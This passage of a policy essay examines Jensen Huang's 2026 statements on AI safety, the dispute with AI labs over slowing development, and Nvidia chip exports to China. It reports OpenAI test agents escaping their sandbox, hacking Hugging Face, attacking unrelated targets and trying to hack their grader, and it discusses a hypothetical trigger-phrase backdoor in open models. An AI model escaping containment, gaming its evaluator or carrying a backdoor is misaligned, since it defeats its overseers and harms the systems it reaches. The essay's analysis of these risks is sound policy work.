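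He argued mainly for the second. Huang described AI as a "five-layer cake" with energy at the bottom, then chips, and applications at the top, and said America should try to win every layer. He said that if Nvidia left China, developers there would write their models for Huawei chips, and that as those models spread to other countries, they would run best on Chinese hardware. Patel doubted this because American laboratories already move their models between different makers' chips. He added that selling electric cars and iPhones in China had not stopped Chinese companies from overtaking the sellers. Huang replied that computing is different because programmers are reluctant to leave a system they know.

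Patel pointed out that Huang seemed to be saying both that Chinese customers would choose Nvidia because its chips were better and that they would do just as well without them. Huang replied that people settle for what they have when nothing better is available, and that Nvidia's chips were better mainly because they are easier to program. He then conceded, "And of course we're going to send them compute. So what?" He considered the benefits to American industry worth it. When asked directly whether a Chinese Mythos, built sooner with Nvidia's help, was a potential downside, he talked about the downside of losing the market instead.

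Patel said Amodei had likened such sales to boasting that Boeing had made the casings for nuclear missiles sold to North Korea. Huang called the comparison "lunacy" and also disliked Patel's milder comparison to enriched uranium. But when Patel asked why compute was not a weapon if it could run a model capable of attacking all American software, Huang first suggested dialogue with researchers, China and every other country so that people would not use the technology that way.

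Huang's case for selling chips depends on the talks succeeding, and to safeguard the sales they would have to stop a government from using hardware it had just bought. That is much more than dialogue must achieve to be worth having. Dialogue is worthwhile if it makes an accident or a misunderstanding somewhat less likely, whether or not the chips are sold.

US chip controls could still affect safety talks, because Beijing could refuse to talk while they are in force or ask for chips in return. In September 2026 it agreed to an official AI dialogue without asking for chips, though the controls were still in force.

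### From April to October

By October Huang's language about China was warmer. He had called China an "adversary" in April, but in the interview footage that Carbonaro describes, he called it a competitor and not an enemy. The shift is smaller than it looks, because in April he had also warned against making an enemy of China. 凤凰网's account of the London briefing does not mention his earlier wish for an American victory, and he appealed for cooperation more strongly there.

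On Patel's podcast, Huang was speaking to people who follow the AI industry closely. He was defending a position on American trade policy, after a year of pressing the Trump administration to relax the export controls. In London he was addressing reporters and two governments, and nobody in the published accounts of the briefing raised Patel's objections.

By October, Huang's proposal had become broader and vaguer. In April he wanted AI researchers from the two countries to meet and agree on what AI must not be used for, and a recent model had just shown why that mattered. In October he wanted companies and governments to take part too, but the goal was only to advance the technology safely, and his reported remarks did not mention forbidden uses.

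In April, when asked what a buyer might do with Nvidia's chips, Huang recommended dialogue and American leadership. By October he had moved towards his critics on this point, telling Bloomberg in an interview carried by The Straits Times that he was willing to cut off an unsafe customer. Patel's hypothetical Chinese laboratory, which trains a model to break into American software, would seem to be such a customer, but Bloomberg had asked about irresponsible developers in general, and Huang did not mention China in his answer.

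## Huang's dispute with the AI laboratories over slowing down

In London, Huang asked for cooperation on safety but did not say what work this would involve. He had been far more specific between July and September 2026, mostly in arguments with AI laboratories that wanted a way to slow down. Those arguments show what he thought American and Chinese developers could usefully do together, and that he saw no need for anyone to agree on a slower pace.

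### What he said from July to September

On 21 July Huang told Axios it was "complete nonsense" that AI would end humanity or destroy half of American jobs. He thought it more dangerous to scare workers and companies away from using AI. He urged policymakers to consult more than "one or two" chief executives and suggested that some companies hoped for regulations "to their advantage". He did not name any, but OpenAI and Anthropic had been pressing Washington to take the risks seriously.

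That month, agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. A week after the news, more than a thousand employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools that a slowdown would need, but does not ask for an immediate slowdown. The signatories include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. Both companies backed the statement, according to 虎嗅's *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, opposed it the same day, although Meta's chief scientist had signed.

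The dispute intensified in September. On the 8th Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic. In online posts, Coxon accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives" and said that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The first post drew 172 million views, according to *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026). Four days later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay asking the whole industry to slow down. By that night the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed, according to *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* (Parekh, 2026). Parekh sided with Huang, who had already dissented.

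Huang answered the essay within days at the All-In Summit, a conference linked to a technology podcast. The Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 published a transcript in *黄仁勋发声* (2026). Huang said everyone should take the essay's points on safety very seriously, and he praised Coxon's courage in speaking up. But he thought Amodei's predictions had no basis in science. He said laboratories could voluntarily pause or slow down if they felt their company was out of control. Dina's headline dates that remark to August, but Huang was replying to an essay of 12 September.

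President Trump phoned during the session and called the fear of AI a hoax. Dina reports that Huang did not adopt the word, but 华尔街见闻 reports that after the call he praised Trump for seeing through the hoax.

On 18 September CBS released part of an interview in which Huang put the chance of AI ending the world by 2030 at zero. He probably chose that year because warnings like Coxon's mentioned the end of the decade. CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang calls for AI to be developed* reports that he also called for going "as fast as we can". In the full interview, released two days later, he dismissed "doomsday narratives", according to CBS News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings*. He also said of the AI leaders that "they must be doing it for ulterior reasons", which Hong (2026) used as a headline in Fortune.

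Huang gave his fullest account of safety in the interview with Ezra Klein, published on 23 September. "If your product is not ready to ship, don't ship the product," he said (Dina, 2026, *'Don't ship the product'*). A day later, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang dismisses AI fears as 'distraction'* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that he called existential fears a distraction "not grounded on science".

### Safety as engineering

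Huang told Klein that an agent is software with an objective, and that many agents working together are a form of distributed computing, which engineers have understood for decades. In his view the attack on Hugging Face exposed two engineering problems, containment and alignment.

Developers usually contain AI agents in a sandbox, a closed environment with few outside connections and tightly limited permissions. OpenAI's agents got out of their sandbox, so it needed fixing.

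Huang uses "alignment" to mean telling the software which ways of reaching its objective are off limits. If an agent is rewarded for its test score, stealing the answers may be the quickest way to a high one, so it is unsurprising if the agent looks for them. A list of forbidden methods, however, covers only those somebody has thought of. Many safety researchers use the word more broadly. They also want to know whether a model will keep to its developers' intentions in situations nobody foresaw, or when it detects that it is not being monitored.

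Huang was impatient with language that makes software sound human. When Klein described agents as relentless, Huang replied that they have no willpower, only electrical power, according to 冷眸. He pointed out that programmers were "spawning" and "killing" processes decades ago without thinking of them as people. His complaint about vocabulary is fair, but a program with no will of its own can still break into a computer.

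Huang told Klein that Nvidia puts about 80% of its effort into verification (checking that a design works) and 20% into design. Most AI laboratories put 80% into making models more capable. Huang expected them to reverse that split, and thought the compute they use for evaluation could grow tenfold.

Those figures would themselves amount to a slowdown. Suppose a laboratory spends 80 units on capability and 20 on testing. If it reverses the shares and keeps the same budget, capability spending falls by three quarters. If testing instead grows tenfold, to 200 units, and makes up 80% of a larger budget, capability gets 50 units. Testing would have to grow sixteenfold for capability spending to return to 80 units. Huang did not draw this conclusion, and he may have expected budgets to grow enough to avoid a slowdown, in which case Nvidia would sell much of the extra compute.

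Huang thought existing law gave companies enough reason to be careful. A carmaker that knows a new model is unsafe must not sell it, and an AI company that ships an unsafe product faces civil and perhaps criminal liability. *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI doomsday fears* (Revell, 2026) also reports that he preferred existing laws to new AI regulation. At the All-In Summit he said that regulation should deal with problems that have actually occurred, and that all of them so far had come from the frontier laboratories because nobody else had enough compute to cause them. He did support one new check, third-party safety auditors, which he compared to the financial industry's independent auditors.

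Huang believed that faster progress in AI would supply the remaining tools, and Nvidia had begun to offer some. A summary of a CNBC interview, posted on the forum Free Republic in late September, describes OpenShell as open-source software for containing agents and Sentry as a chip for monitoring them. Together they are supposed to control what an agent can access and do while it works. Huang compared this to a web browser, which runs code from strangers' websites without giving that code full access to the computer.

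The comparison works best for an agent with a narrow job. A website rarely needs a user's files, so a browser can block access to them. But a company may want an agent to read its email, change its software and spend its money, and an agent with all those permissions can do a lot of damage without leaving its sandbox.

### Amodei's case for a slower pace

In January 2026, Amodei still thought a slowdown was impossible. He believed that autocracies would carry on if democracies slowed down, as Puel (2026) recalls in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA (texte intégral)*. Amodei gives two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) for changing his mind.

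The first is recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build the next generation of AI. Amodei wrote that it had sped up progress drastically since about the summer and could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results.

His second reason was the attack on Hugging Face. The agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the system that was grading them. Amodei conceded that the damage was minimal, but he worried that in six to twelve months a more capable swarm with the same faults might be able to take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He put the possible damage at hundreds of billions of dollars. Anthropic had had similar but less severe incidents, so he did not treat the attack as one company's failure.

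Amodei also said researchers would use the extra time to learn how dangerous behaviour arises in AI models and how to prevent it. He thought the 2023 proposals to pause AI made little sense, because researchers could learn little about such behaviour from the weak models of that period. Current models can deceive, cheat and attack computers, so researchers can now study these faults. He argued that an extra year or two of this work could greatly reduce the risk.

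His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators continuous access, much like an employee's. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished products. Anthropic committed to this at once, without waiting for others.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Some of this would need government support, because it is legally difficult for competitors to coordinate.
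3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can, and take seriously the problem of checking compliance.

Companies would keep training models during the slowdown. In November, Amodei again rejected a full stop as "both infeasible and undesirable" (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). He wanted companies to take enough time to make each model safe, and outside evaluators to confirm that they had done so.

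### Can a company slow down by itself?

The employees' statement and Amodei's second step both rest on the claim that competition can push laboratories to move faster than they want to. Suppose two laboratories would each prefer that both spend six more months on testing. If only one waits, it loses customers to the other, so both may rush. *Pacing the Frontier* describes countries as being in the same position.

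Huang disagreed, telling Klein that nobody was forcing the laboratories to release products they had not tested. He found it strange that chief executives wanted exemptions from antitrust and product liability law before they would slow down, and said he had never heard such a request before. He is right that a company may lawfully slow down alone, and Amodei concedes this in his first step. But the second step requires an agreement between competitors, which antitrust law restricts. Amodei does not ask for relief from liability in his outline of the three steps.

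Liability might solve part of the competition problem, since a company that expects to pay for the harm it causes gains less by rushing. It works less well for very large harms. If a careless release has a 1% chance of causing $500 billion of damage, the expected cost to society is $5 billion. A company worth $50 billion can lose at most $50 billion, so its own expected loss is at most $0.5 billion, a tenth of society's. The richest laboratories could pay more, but the smaller rivals with the most to gain from hurrying could not.

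Huang and the laboratories disagree most sharply over when the danger begins. Huang's rule, "Don't ship," applies to release, and Klein pointed out that OpenAI had never released the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Huang replied that the laboratory should find the cause and improve its process. He said that if it claimed "There is no way to contain our experiments," then "we have to shut the labs down." TechSpot reported this under the headline *Jensen Huang says AI labs that can't control their systems should shut down*. Eight days before, according to the All-In transcript, he had suggested that engineers go in and help such a laboratory.

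Shutting a laboratory is harsher than anything in Amodei's three steps, but it would apply only after the laboratory had recognised that it could not control its experiments, which Huang thought very unlikely. A laboratory may not recognise this in time if its models behave well in tests and badly elsewhere. Amodei's evaluators would be present earlier, during training. Huang's auditors could do similar work with the same access, but he did not say how much they should see.

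Recursive self-improvement makes the timing more important. Huang told Klein that computers have always helped to design better computers, and at the All-In Summit he said that some people had turned the term into a weapon. He argued that a company could use the technique internally as long as it tested the product before release. Amodei worries about the internal use. Suppose the first new model takes twelve months to build, each later one takes two thirds as long as the one before, and thorough testing always takes three months. By the fifth model, building takes less than two and a half months and testing is the slower step. A company that skips the tests then gains more with every generation, even before it releases anything. Huang admitted to Klein that the cycle was getting faster, but he did not say what would happen if testing could not keep up.

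Each side also doubted the other's motives. Huang had hinted since July that the laboratories wanted rules that would favour them. Karpf (2026) shares some of this suspicion in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noting that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. But Karpf also objects to letting the industry police itself, which Huang's rule would do by letting each company judge whether it was ready. Huang had an interest too, because laboratories in a hurry buy more chips. These interests don't show who is right about the risk, because a company can profit from a rule that is also a good idea.

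Both men wanted much more testing and some kind of outside check, and both expected AI to help with defence. They disagreed over whether a company can be trusted to notice that it should stop, and whether it will stop if its competitors don't.

### Zero risk and a "potentially dangerous" technology

There is more than one way to reconcile Huang's figure of zero with his London remark that AI was potentially dangerous, although the two seem to conflict.

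The simplest reading is that they concern different harms. AI agents can break into a hospital's computers or shut down a port without ending the world. Someone who is certain that humanity will survive until 2030 can still want to prevent such attacks, and can want China's help because they cross borders easily. This reading relies only on what Huang said, and it fits his practice of discussing safety in terms of actual incidents.

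He may also have meant that the risk is zero because engineers will do their work. A good bridge, for example, has almost no chance of collapsing, but only because somebody calculated the loads. On this reading, cooperation with China helps keep the risk down. But then Huang cannot use the claim of zero risk to argue against people who want more safety work, because the claim depends on that work being done, including in laboratories he does not control.

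A third possibility is that Huang said "zero" for emphasis and meant "very unlikely". This would bring him close to Amodei, who wrote in the November essay that people can never reduce risks to precisely zero but can make them very small with the right choices. It would also mean that Huang had not given an estimate.

Huang's estimate of zero is hard to defend if taken literally. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has put the chance that AI destroys society at about 10%, and Huang told Klein that this number had no basis in science or research. The same objection applies to Huang's zero. If nobody has good evidence for 10%, the risk may be far lower, but the lack of evidence doesn't make it zero. Evidence also can't change a probability of exactly zero, because the standard rule for updating a probability multiplies it by a factor that reflects what one has learned, and zero times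 anything is zero. Dina notes that the laboratories instead publish risk estimates and capability thresholds, as people do when they are unsure.

Huang's evidence was mostly the poor record of earlier forecasts. Hinton once advised people to stop training radiologists, and hospitals now need more of them than ever. That is a good reason to distrust confident predictions of when a profession will end, but it is weaker evidence about whether developers can control a system that hacks better than they do. His list of failed forecasts also changed between appearances. At the All-In Summit, he included the prediction that AI would write 90% of code. Speaking to Klein, he objected only to the conclusion that nobody would need software engineers.

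Dina reports that Huang told CBS the industry should go "as fast as we can" regardless of anyone else, days after he had said that companies should slow down if they felt out of control. The two remarks are consistent only if he meant "as fast as we safely can". He may have meant this, since he also told CBS that the industry would never ship products before they were ready. If so, he disagrees with the laboratories about how much safety work a model needs, and that determines how fast they should go.

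Huang cannot consistently hold both that extinction is strictly impossible and that a laboratory's experiments might escape and harm the whole world. He raised the second possibility himself when he talked about shutting laboratories down. He thought it far-fetched, but that still means its probability is above zero.

### What each side would ask of China

Huang's account of safety suggests a fairly clear agenda for the cooperation, which he left vague in London. American and Chinese developers could compare sandboxes, tell each other how agents had escaped from them, and develop shared tests and monitors. Neither country would have to slow down or open its data centres to the other.

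Amodei's third step is less specific about what China would do, but in a plan for pacing AI, coordination would most naturally include limits on how quickly either country's laboratories advance without safety checks. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he combined this step with a demand that Washington sell China no powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment and crack down on smuggling. In April, Huang had passed over this policy of talking to China while withholding chips.

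| | Huang | Amodei |
|---|---|---|
| What China would do | Talk and share safety practice | Coordinate on safety, probably including limits on development |
| Who sets the pace | Each company | Companies and governments together |
| Need to check compliance | Small for shared methods | Large |
| Advanced American chips | Sell them | Withhold them |

Beijing has an obvious reason to prefer the left-hand column. Amodei wrote that pacing could give companies time for safety work without sacrificing the American lead. In effect, this asks China to accept limits while it is behind. China's commerce ministry attacked the essay within two days. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees with Amodei that the United States cannot stop alone, but finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He also asks how China would react to an overwhelming American advantage. If Beijing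 expected the limits to produce one, it would have little reason to agree to them.

Huang's agenda would be easier to start, but it doesn't explain how to enforce safety across borders. He relied on liability to make companies careful, but an American victim would have trouble collecting damages from a Chinese laboratory, and vice versa. He also didn't explain who would close an uncontrollable laboratory in China, or how anyone in the United States would learn that it needed closing. Sharing methods helps laboratories that already want to be careful but doesn't restrain one that is willing to take the risk.

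Limits would restrain it only if each government could check the other. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* argues that suitable technology would let both countries slow automated AI development without naively trusting each other, and cites nuclear agreements as a precedent. AI would be harder to inspect in one respect, because a data centre looks much the same from outside whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Inspectors would probably need information from the chips or from inside the laboratory. Nvidia's engineers know more about the chips than almost anyone, which could make the company more useful to Amodei's plan than to Huang's.

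IFP, an American think tank, takes a position in between, recommending that the United States use its official dialogue with China to write joint guidelines on the risks of rapid AI progress, and that it prepare ways to verify an agreement before one is reached. The kind of cooperation Huang proposes could contribute to this, because two governments cannot agree that laboratories must stop when a model fails a safety test until their researchers agree on the test.

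## Chip sales to China and the question of Nvidia's interest

The obvious reason to distrust Huang's call for cooperation is that Nvidia wanted to sell chips in China, and better US-China relations might have helped. How much they could have helped depends on who was blocking the sales, which by October 2026 was mainly the Chinese government.

### From 95% of the market to none

The Biden administration first cut China off from high-end AI chips in October 2022. Built In's *A Guide to How America Controls Nvidia Chip Exports to China* explains that the aim was to keep processors such as Nvidia's A100 from China's military and surveillance agencies. Nvidia then designed a weaker chip that met the limits. A year later, the administration extended the rules to other chips built on the same designs, so suppliers had to apply for licences or slow their products down.

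In April 2025 the Trump administration began requiring licences for some of the chips Nvidia was still selling to China (Ma, 2025, *Jensen Huang says Nvidia went from 95% market share in China*). In August it granted some licences in return for a share of the revenue. But Chinese regulators reportedly told companies not to buy the chips Nvidia had designed to comply with American rules.

In October 2025 Huang told the trading firm Citadel Securities that Nvidia was "100% out of China". "We went from 95% market share to 0%," he said, blaming American policy. Later that month, according to TechRepublic's *Nvidia CEO* (2025), he acknowledged Beijing's part, saying of the Chinese authorities that "they don't want Nvidia to be there right now".

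Huang's figure of zero was almost exactly right for legal sales. Nvidia's *NVDA Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025) gives revenue of $57 billion for the quarter that ended that month. A summary of the call by VectorShift puts sales of the H20, the chip Nvidia had made for China, at about $50 million, less than a thousandth of the total. But China was still using Nvidia chips that Huang's figure leaves out, some smuggled in and others rented by Chinese companies in other countries.

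### The H200 licences

On 8 December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to "approved customers" in China. The H200 belongs to Hopper, the generation before Blackwell, and can train advanced models. According to DW, Trump wrote that the United States would receive 25% and that Xi had "responded positively". Bloomberg's *Nvidia Wins Trump’s Approval to Sell H200 AI Chips in China* (2025) expected the decision to win back billions of dollars in lost business. Reuters' *US to allow Nvidia H200 chip shipments to China, Trump says* (2025) was more cautious, because Beijing had told companies not to use American technology.

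The chips are made in Taiwan and must go to the United States for laboratory tests before they can go to China. *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) explains that the government collects its 25% as a tariff when the chips enter the country. It probably taxes them as imports because the US constitution forbids taxes on exports.

A Commerce Department rule put the decision into effect in January 2026. Under the rule, officials judge each licence application on its merits instead of presuming they will refuse it, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. Nvidia must keep the American market adequately supplied, Chinese buyers may not use the chips for military purposes, and China may import at most half as many as Nvidia sells to American customers, according to the Associated Press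 (2026). Blackwell chips and their successors stayed off limits.

Deliveries took months to begin. In February a Commerce Department official told Congress that Nvidia had sold no H200s to China (Bloomberg, *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says*, 2026). By mid-May about ten Chinese companies had American licences but had received no chips, according to TechRepublic's *US Approves Nvidia H200 Sales to China, But Shipments Remain Stalled* (2026). In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, told a House committee that "very few" had shipped (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026).

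Washington does not seem to have delayed the sales. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Kessler pressed staff to approve them faster. Beijing was the obstacle. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that it let in the first chips in August under case-by-case import licences, and that most of each company's allowance had to stay outside mainland China.

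The rest were stuck in Hong Kong, according to *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. The table compares the report's figures with the American limits. The first row relies on an estimate by the think tank CNAS, quoted in *Regulations and implications of selling Nvidia's H200 chips*, that Nvidia had sold around two million H200s in the United States.

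| Stage | H200 chips | Source |
|---|---|---|
| American ceiling, half of US sales | About 1,000,000 | Calculated from the CNAS estimate |
| American licences, if ten companies each got the reported maximum of 100,000 | Up to 1,000,000 | Calculated from James |
| In storage in Hong Kong, early November | About 600,000 | AsiaOne |
| Possible total of Chinese approvals, as of July | Under 200,000 | AsiaOne |
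| Received by each of several large internet companies | About 10,000 | AsiaOne |

Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). At a guessed price of $30,000 a chip, that would be 80,000 chips. This is consistent with several companies receiving 10,000 each, but it is far short of 600,000. Either Nvidia had not yet booked most of the Hong Kong stock as sales to China, or the two anonymous sources for the 600,000 figure put it too high.

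Chinese companies were also trying to buy a weaker product that complied with the export rules. Six days after the London briefing, Reuters' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026) reported that the three companies had ordered more than three million RTX PRO 5500 graphics cards. Stan's *Nvidia blames “outdated” curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s* (2026) reported that Nvidia may fill only 5% to 10% of the orders and blames "outdated" curbs. Filling even that share would bring in roughly $2 billion to $3.5 billion.

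### What Nvidia stood to gain

According to VectorShift, Huang valued the Chinese market for data-centre chips at about $50 billion a year. Nvidia (2026) reported revenue of $96.2 billion for the quarter that ended in July 2026, a rate of about $385 billion a year. Winning the whole Chinese market would therefore have added about 13% to its revenue. At Nvidia's gross margin of 75%, those sales would have earned it more than $37 billion a year before operating costs and tax.

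Nvidia was doing very well without that money. It forecast $108 billion for the following quarter on the assumption that China would buy no data-centre compute, and the $2.4 billion that China had spent was about 2% of that forecast. In 2025 Huang had said that any Chinese business would be "a bonus". Nvidia could still want that business, and Huang had lobbied for months to get the H200 rules relaxed.

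Huang also had a longer-term reason to sell in China. "We also need to be in China to win their developers," he said in October 2025, and in April 2026 he called giving up the Chinese market "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). If programmers are slow to change systems, as he told Patel, losing a generation of Chinese developers might cost Nvidia more than losing any one year's sales.

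Good relations between the US and China had already helped Nvidia once, when Trump approved H200 sales to China after trade negotiations and a summit with Xi. But Beijing limits chip imports because it does not want to depend on American technology, and talks on AI safety would not change that.

Some kinds of safety cooperation would hurt Nvidia. A joint limit on training would reduce demand for chips, and inspectors might want Nvidia to build monitoring into its products. Huang proposed dialogue and shared safety practice, which would cost Nvidia almost nothing. A critic could fairly object that he wanted the kind of cooperation that suited his company.

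### Chinese open-weight models

In July 2026 Huang defended Chinese open-weight models while Washington was discussing how to restrict them. *As Washington panics about Chinese AI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the White House considered making American companies that use such models guarantee their security and accept liability for breaches. Bessent said the government was also checking Chinese models for stolen American technology and could impose sanctions.

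The alleged theft is distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's answers. This is much cheaper than developing the same abilities from scratch, and American laboratories say Chinese rivals have distilled their models. Huang told Axios that learning from other sources of knowledge is "fundamental to intelligence". He thought companies should face consequences if they broke contracts or violated privacy, but that the government should leave the models alone.

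Huang was open about the commercial side, saying in the same interview that "free AI should be great for chips." In July, a million tokens of output cost $50 from Anthropic's Fable 5, $15 from Kimi K3 and 87 cents from DeepSeek V4, Quiroz-Gutierrez reports. When the price falls, companies start using AI for work that was not worth $50 before, and the extra tokens take more computing time on chips. Nvidia earns nothing from the price of tokens, so it can gain from cheap models that take business from its customers.

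Some cheap models, however, are cheap because they need less computation. If a model needs a third as much computation per token, demand for chips rises only if people use more than three times as many tokens. Investors doubted that usage would grow that much, and sold Nvidia shares after Kimi K3 came out, as they had after DeepSeek's success in January 2025. The 2025 fear proved wrong, at least for Nvidia's sales, which more than doubled in the year to July 2026.

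Open models can also increase demand for chips by spreading the work over more owners. A laboratory that serves customers worldwide can keep its chips busy day and night. A company that runs a model only for its own staff might use its chips for eight hours a day, and would then need three times as many for the same daily output.

Nvidia needs no export licence for most of this business. An American bank, for example, can run Kimi K3 on chips in Ohio. Nvidia has also tuned DeepSeek and Alibaba models, as well as some Western models, for its desktop and workstation products. It would therefore have had a reason to oppose a ban on Chinese models even if it could never sell another chip in China.

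Huang's security argument was only partly convincing. He called it a "misconception" that a downloaded model gives Beijing a backdoor, since a company can run it in a sandbox and control what it has access to. A sandbox can stop a model from sending data back to its developer. But a developer could train a model to write faulty code whenever a prompt contains a certain phrase. A sandbox would not protect a company that installed the code, and this behavior is hard to detect even when the weights are public. Nobody in these accounts found such behavior in a Chinese model.

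He also warned that a world with only one model would have a "single point of attack". Having a variety of models helps, but if half the world's companies download the same open model, an attacker can study it privately for as long as they like and then use what they find against all of those companies.

### Do the controls hold Chinese developers back?

In April Huang had played down the controls by pointing to China's plentiful energy, its domestic chips and its ability to connect many weak processors. Connecting more chips can make up for weaker ones up to a point. During training, each chip handles a share of the work, and the chips exchange results after every step. If a Chinese chip did a third of the work of an H200, a cluster to match 100,000 H200s would need at least 300,000 of them. At 700 watts a chip, the cluster would draw 210 megawatts instead of 70. It would also lose more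 time to communication, because more chips would have to wait for one another.

China can supply the extra electricity that less efficient chips need, but someone still has to manufacture all 300,000 of them. Huang's argument therefore depends on how many good chips Chinese factories can make, and the evidence from 2026 suggests that they can't make enough.

AsiaOne reported in November that Chinese alternatives had yet to match the H200. By the end of October, an unofficial seller in mainland China was asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier and over $100,000 a chip. Officials had reportedly told companies in July that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training but should run their models on Chinese processors first. Beijing apparently considered domestic chips good enough for running models but still saw a need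 for American chips for training.

The order for three million graphics cards also suggests a shortage. Free Press Journal's *Chinese Tech Firms ByteDance, Alibaba & Tencent Order Over ₹3.3 Lakh Crore* describes the companies as seeking the most powerful Nvidia product they could legally obtain. They would be unlikely to order $35 billion worth of second-rate hardware if Huawei could meet their needs. The order may overstate demand, though, because buyers who expect to receive a tenth of what they request have a reason to inflate their requests.

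Blockport's *Nvidia H200 Licenses Approved but Shipments Blocked by China* reports that DeepSeek adapted its V4 model to Huawei's Ascend processors for both training and running. This shows that Chinese chips can handle both tasks, but not how many are available or what they cost.

American rules caused only part of the shortage. Beijing also let in far fewer H200s than Washington had licensed. At 40% of their peak speed, 10,000 H200s would need about 290 days for a training run of 10²⁶ operations, while 100,000 would need 29. If a Chinese company had an American licence for 100,000 but received only 10,000, its own government would have caused most of that delay. However, the newer Blackwell chips would have been faster than H200s, and only Washington was blocking those.

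### Smuggled and rented chips

Some chips also reach China despite the controls. Three people told Reuters that small quantities of H200s had entered the country through intermediaries and indirect routes. Sellers on the mainland were offering servers with Blackwell chips, which cannot legally enter the country, for more than 20 million yuan. Such high prices suggest that smuggling helps a few buyers but cannot supply an industry, because competition among smugglers would lower prices if they could bring in as many chips as they liked.

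Chinese companies can get more compute by using chips abroad. An engineer in Beijing can log in to a data centre in Malaysia and train a model there without any chip entering China. MacCarthy reports that Chris McGuire, who helped to tighten the controls under Biden, wants to ban Chinese companies from renting chips this way if they may not buy them. Beijing also pushes companies to use chips abroad by requiring that most of each H200 allowance stay outside the mainland.

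Foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies may have bought Blackwell chips outright. At the July hearing, Bill Huizenga, a Republican congressman, criticised guidance from the Commerce Department that seemed to let them keep chips acquired through "smuggling or other loopholes". Kessler answered that companies without a licence should report the violation themselves. Huizenga called this circular and unacceptable.

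The controls raise the price of compute in China and limit how much a company can assemble in one place, but they don't stop a determined laboratory from building a good model. Kimi K3 came close to the best American models while the controls were in force. The American laboratories' claims about distillation, if true, help explain how, because copying some of an American model's abilities takes much less compute than developing them.

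Huang was right that export controls could not keep China from having capable AI, but wrong to suggest that China already had all the compute it needed. Nvidia's own order book was among the best evidence that China needed more.

### The critics and the self-sufficiency reply

A group of Democratic senators objected to the H200 sales, saying the chips could aid China's military, help it carry out cyberattacks and strengthen its manufacturing, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal's *Sales of a powerful Nvidia AI chip to China gets the greenlight*. Nvidia replied that selling to commercial customers vetted by the Commerce Department struck "a thoughtful balance". Vetting is a limited safeguard, because a military contractor can rent time from an approved cloud company or use a model that the company has trained. Nicholas Burns, Biden's ambassador to China, wants a complete ban on sales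 of advanced chips.

The usual reply is that controls push China to make its own chips. MacCarthy, who called for looser controls in a Brookings Institution article with Carl Schonander, argues that Beijing sees reliance on American chips as a weakness that Washington could exploit at any time. Chinese officials know that Huawei's chips are worse for training, but they would rather put up with that for some years than depend on the United States permanently.

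The H200 episode supports Huang's account of Beijing's motives. When Washington relaxed its rules, Beijing rationed the chips. But this also weakens the case for relaxing the rules. If China is going to build its own chip industry either way, selling it chips will give its developers more compute in the meantime but will not keep them loyal to Nvidia, as Huang hoped it would.

Defenders of the reply can answer that the damage dates from 2022. A country that has lost its supply once will plan for losing it again, even after sales resume. This is plausible, but it would mean the controls were a mistake that selling H200s can no longer undo. The choice in 2026 was between slowing China down a little as it became independent and earning some money from sales in the meantime.

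### Does the interest discredit the call?

Huang had an interest in chip sales to China, which should affect how far people rely on his word. This applies particularly to his claim that China had enough compute, since he wanted it to be true and few listeners could check it. The case for talking to Chinese researchers does not rely on his word in the same way. Anyone can verify that China has capable laboratories and that AI accidents can cross borders, and neither fact depends on Nvidia's business.

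Amodei, who would withhold chips from China, also wants coordination with it, so the desire to sell chips can't explain his position. He has commercial interests too. A ban on Chinese models would protect Anthropic from a competitor that charges less than a third of its price, and chip controls hinder the same competitor. As in the dispute over a slowdown, a commercial motive does not refute either man's argument.

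Huang's interest in selling chips to China may explain why he did not mention the option of holding the talks while keeping the export controls.

### Do safety talks need looser controls?

The September agreement on an AI dialogue shows that talks can start without looser export controls. Beijing is very unlikely to have been holding out for H200s, because it was turning most of them away. It might still ask later for things it wants more, such as Blackwell chips or the machines to make its own chips.

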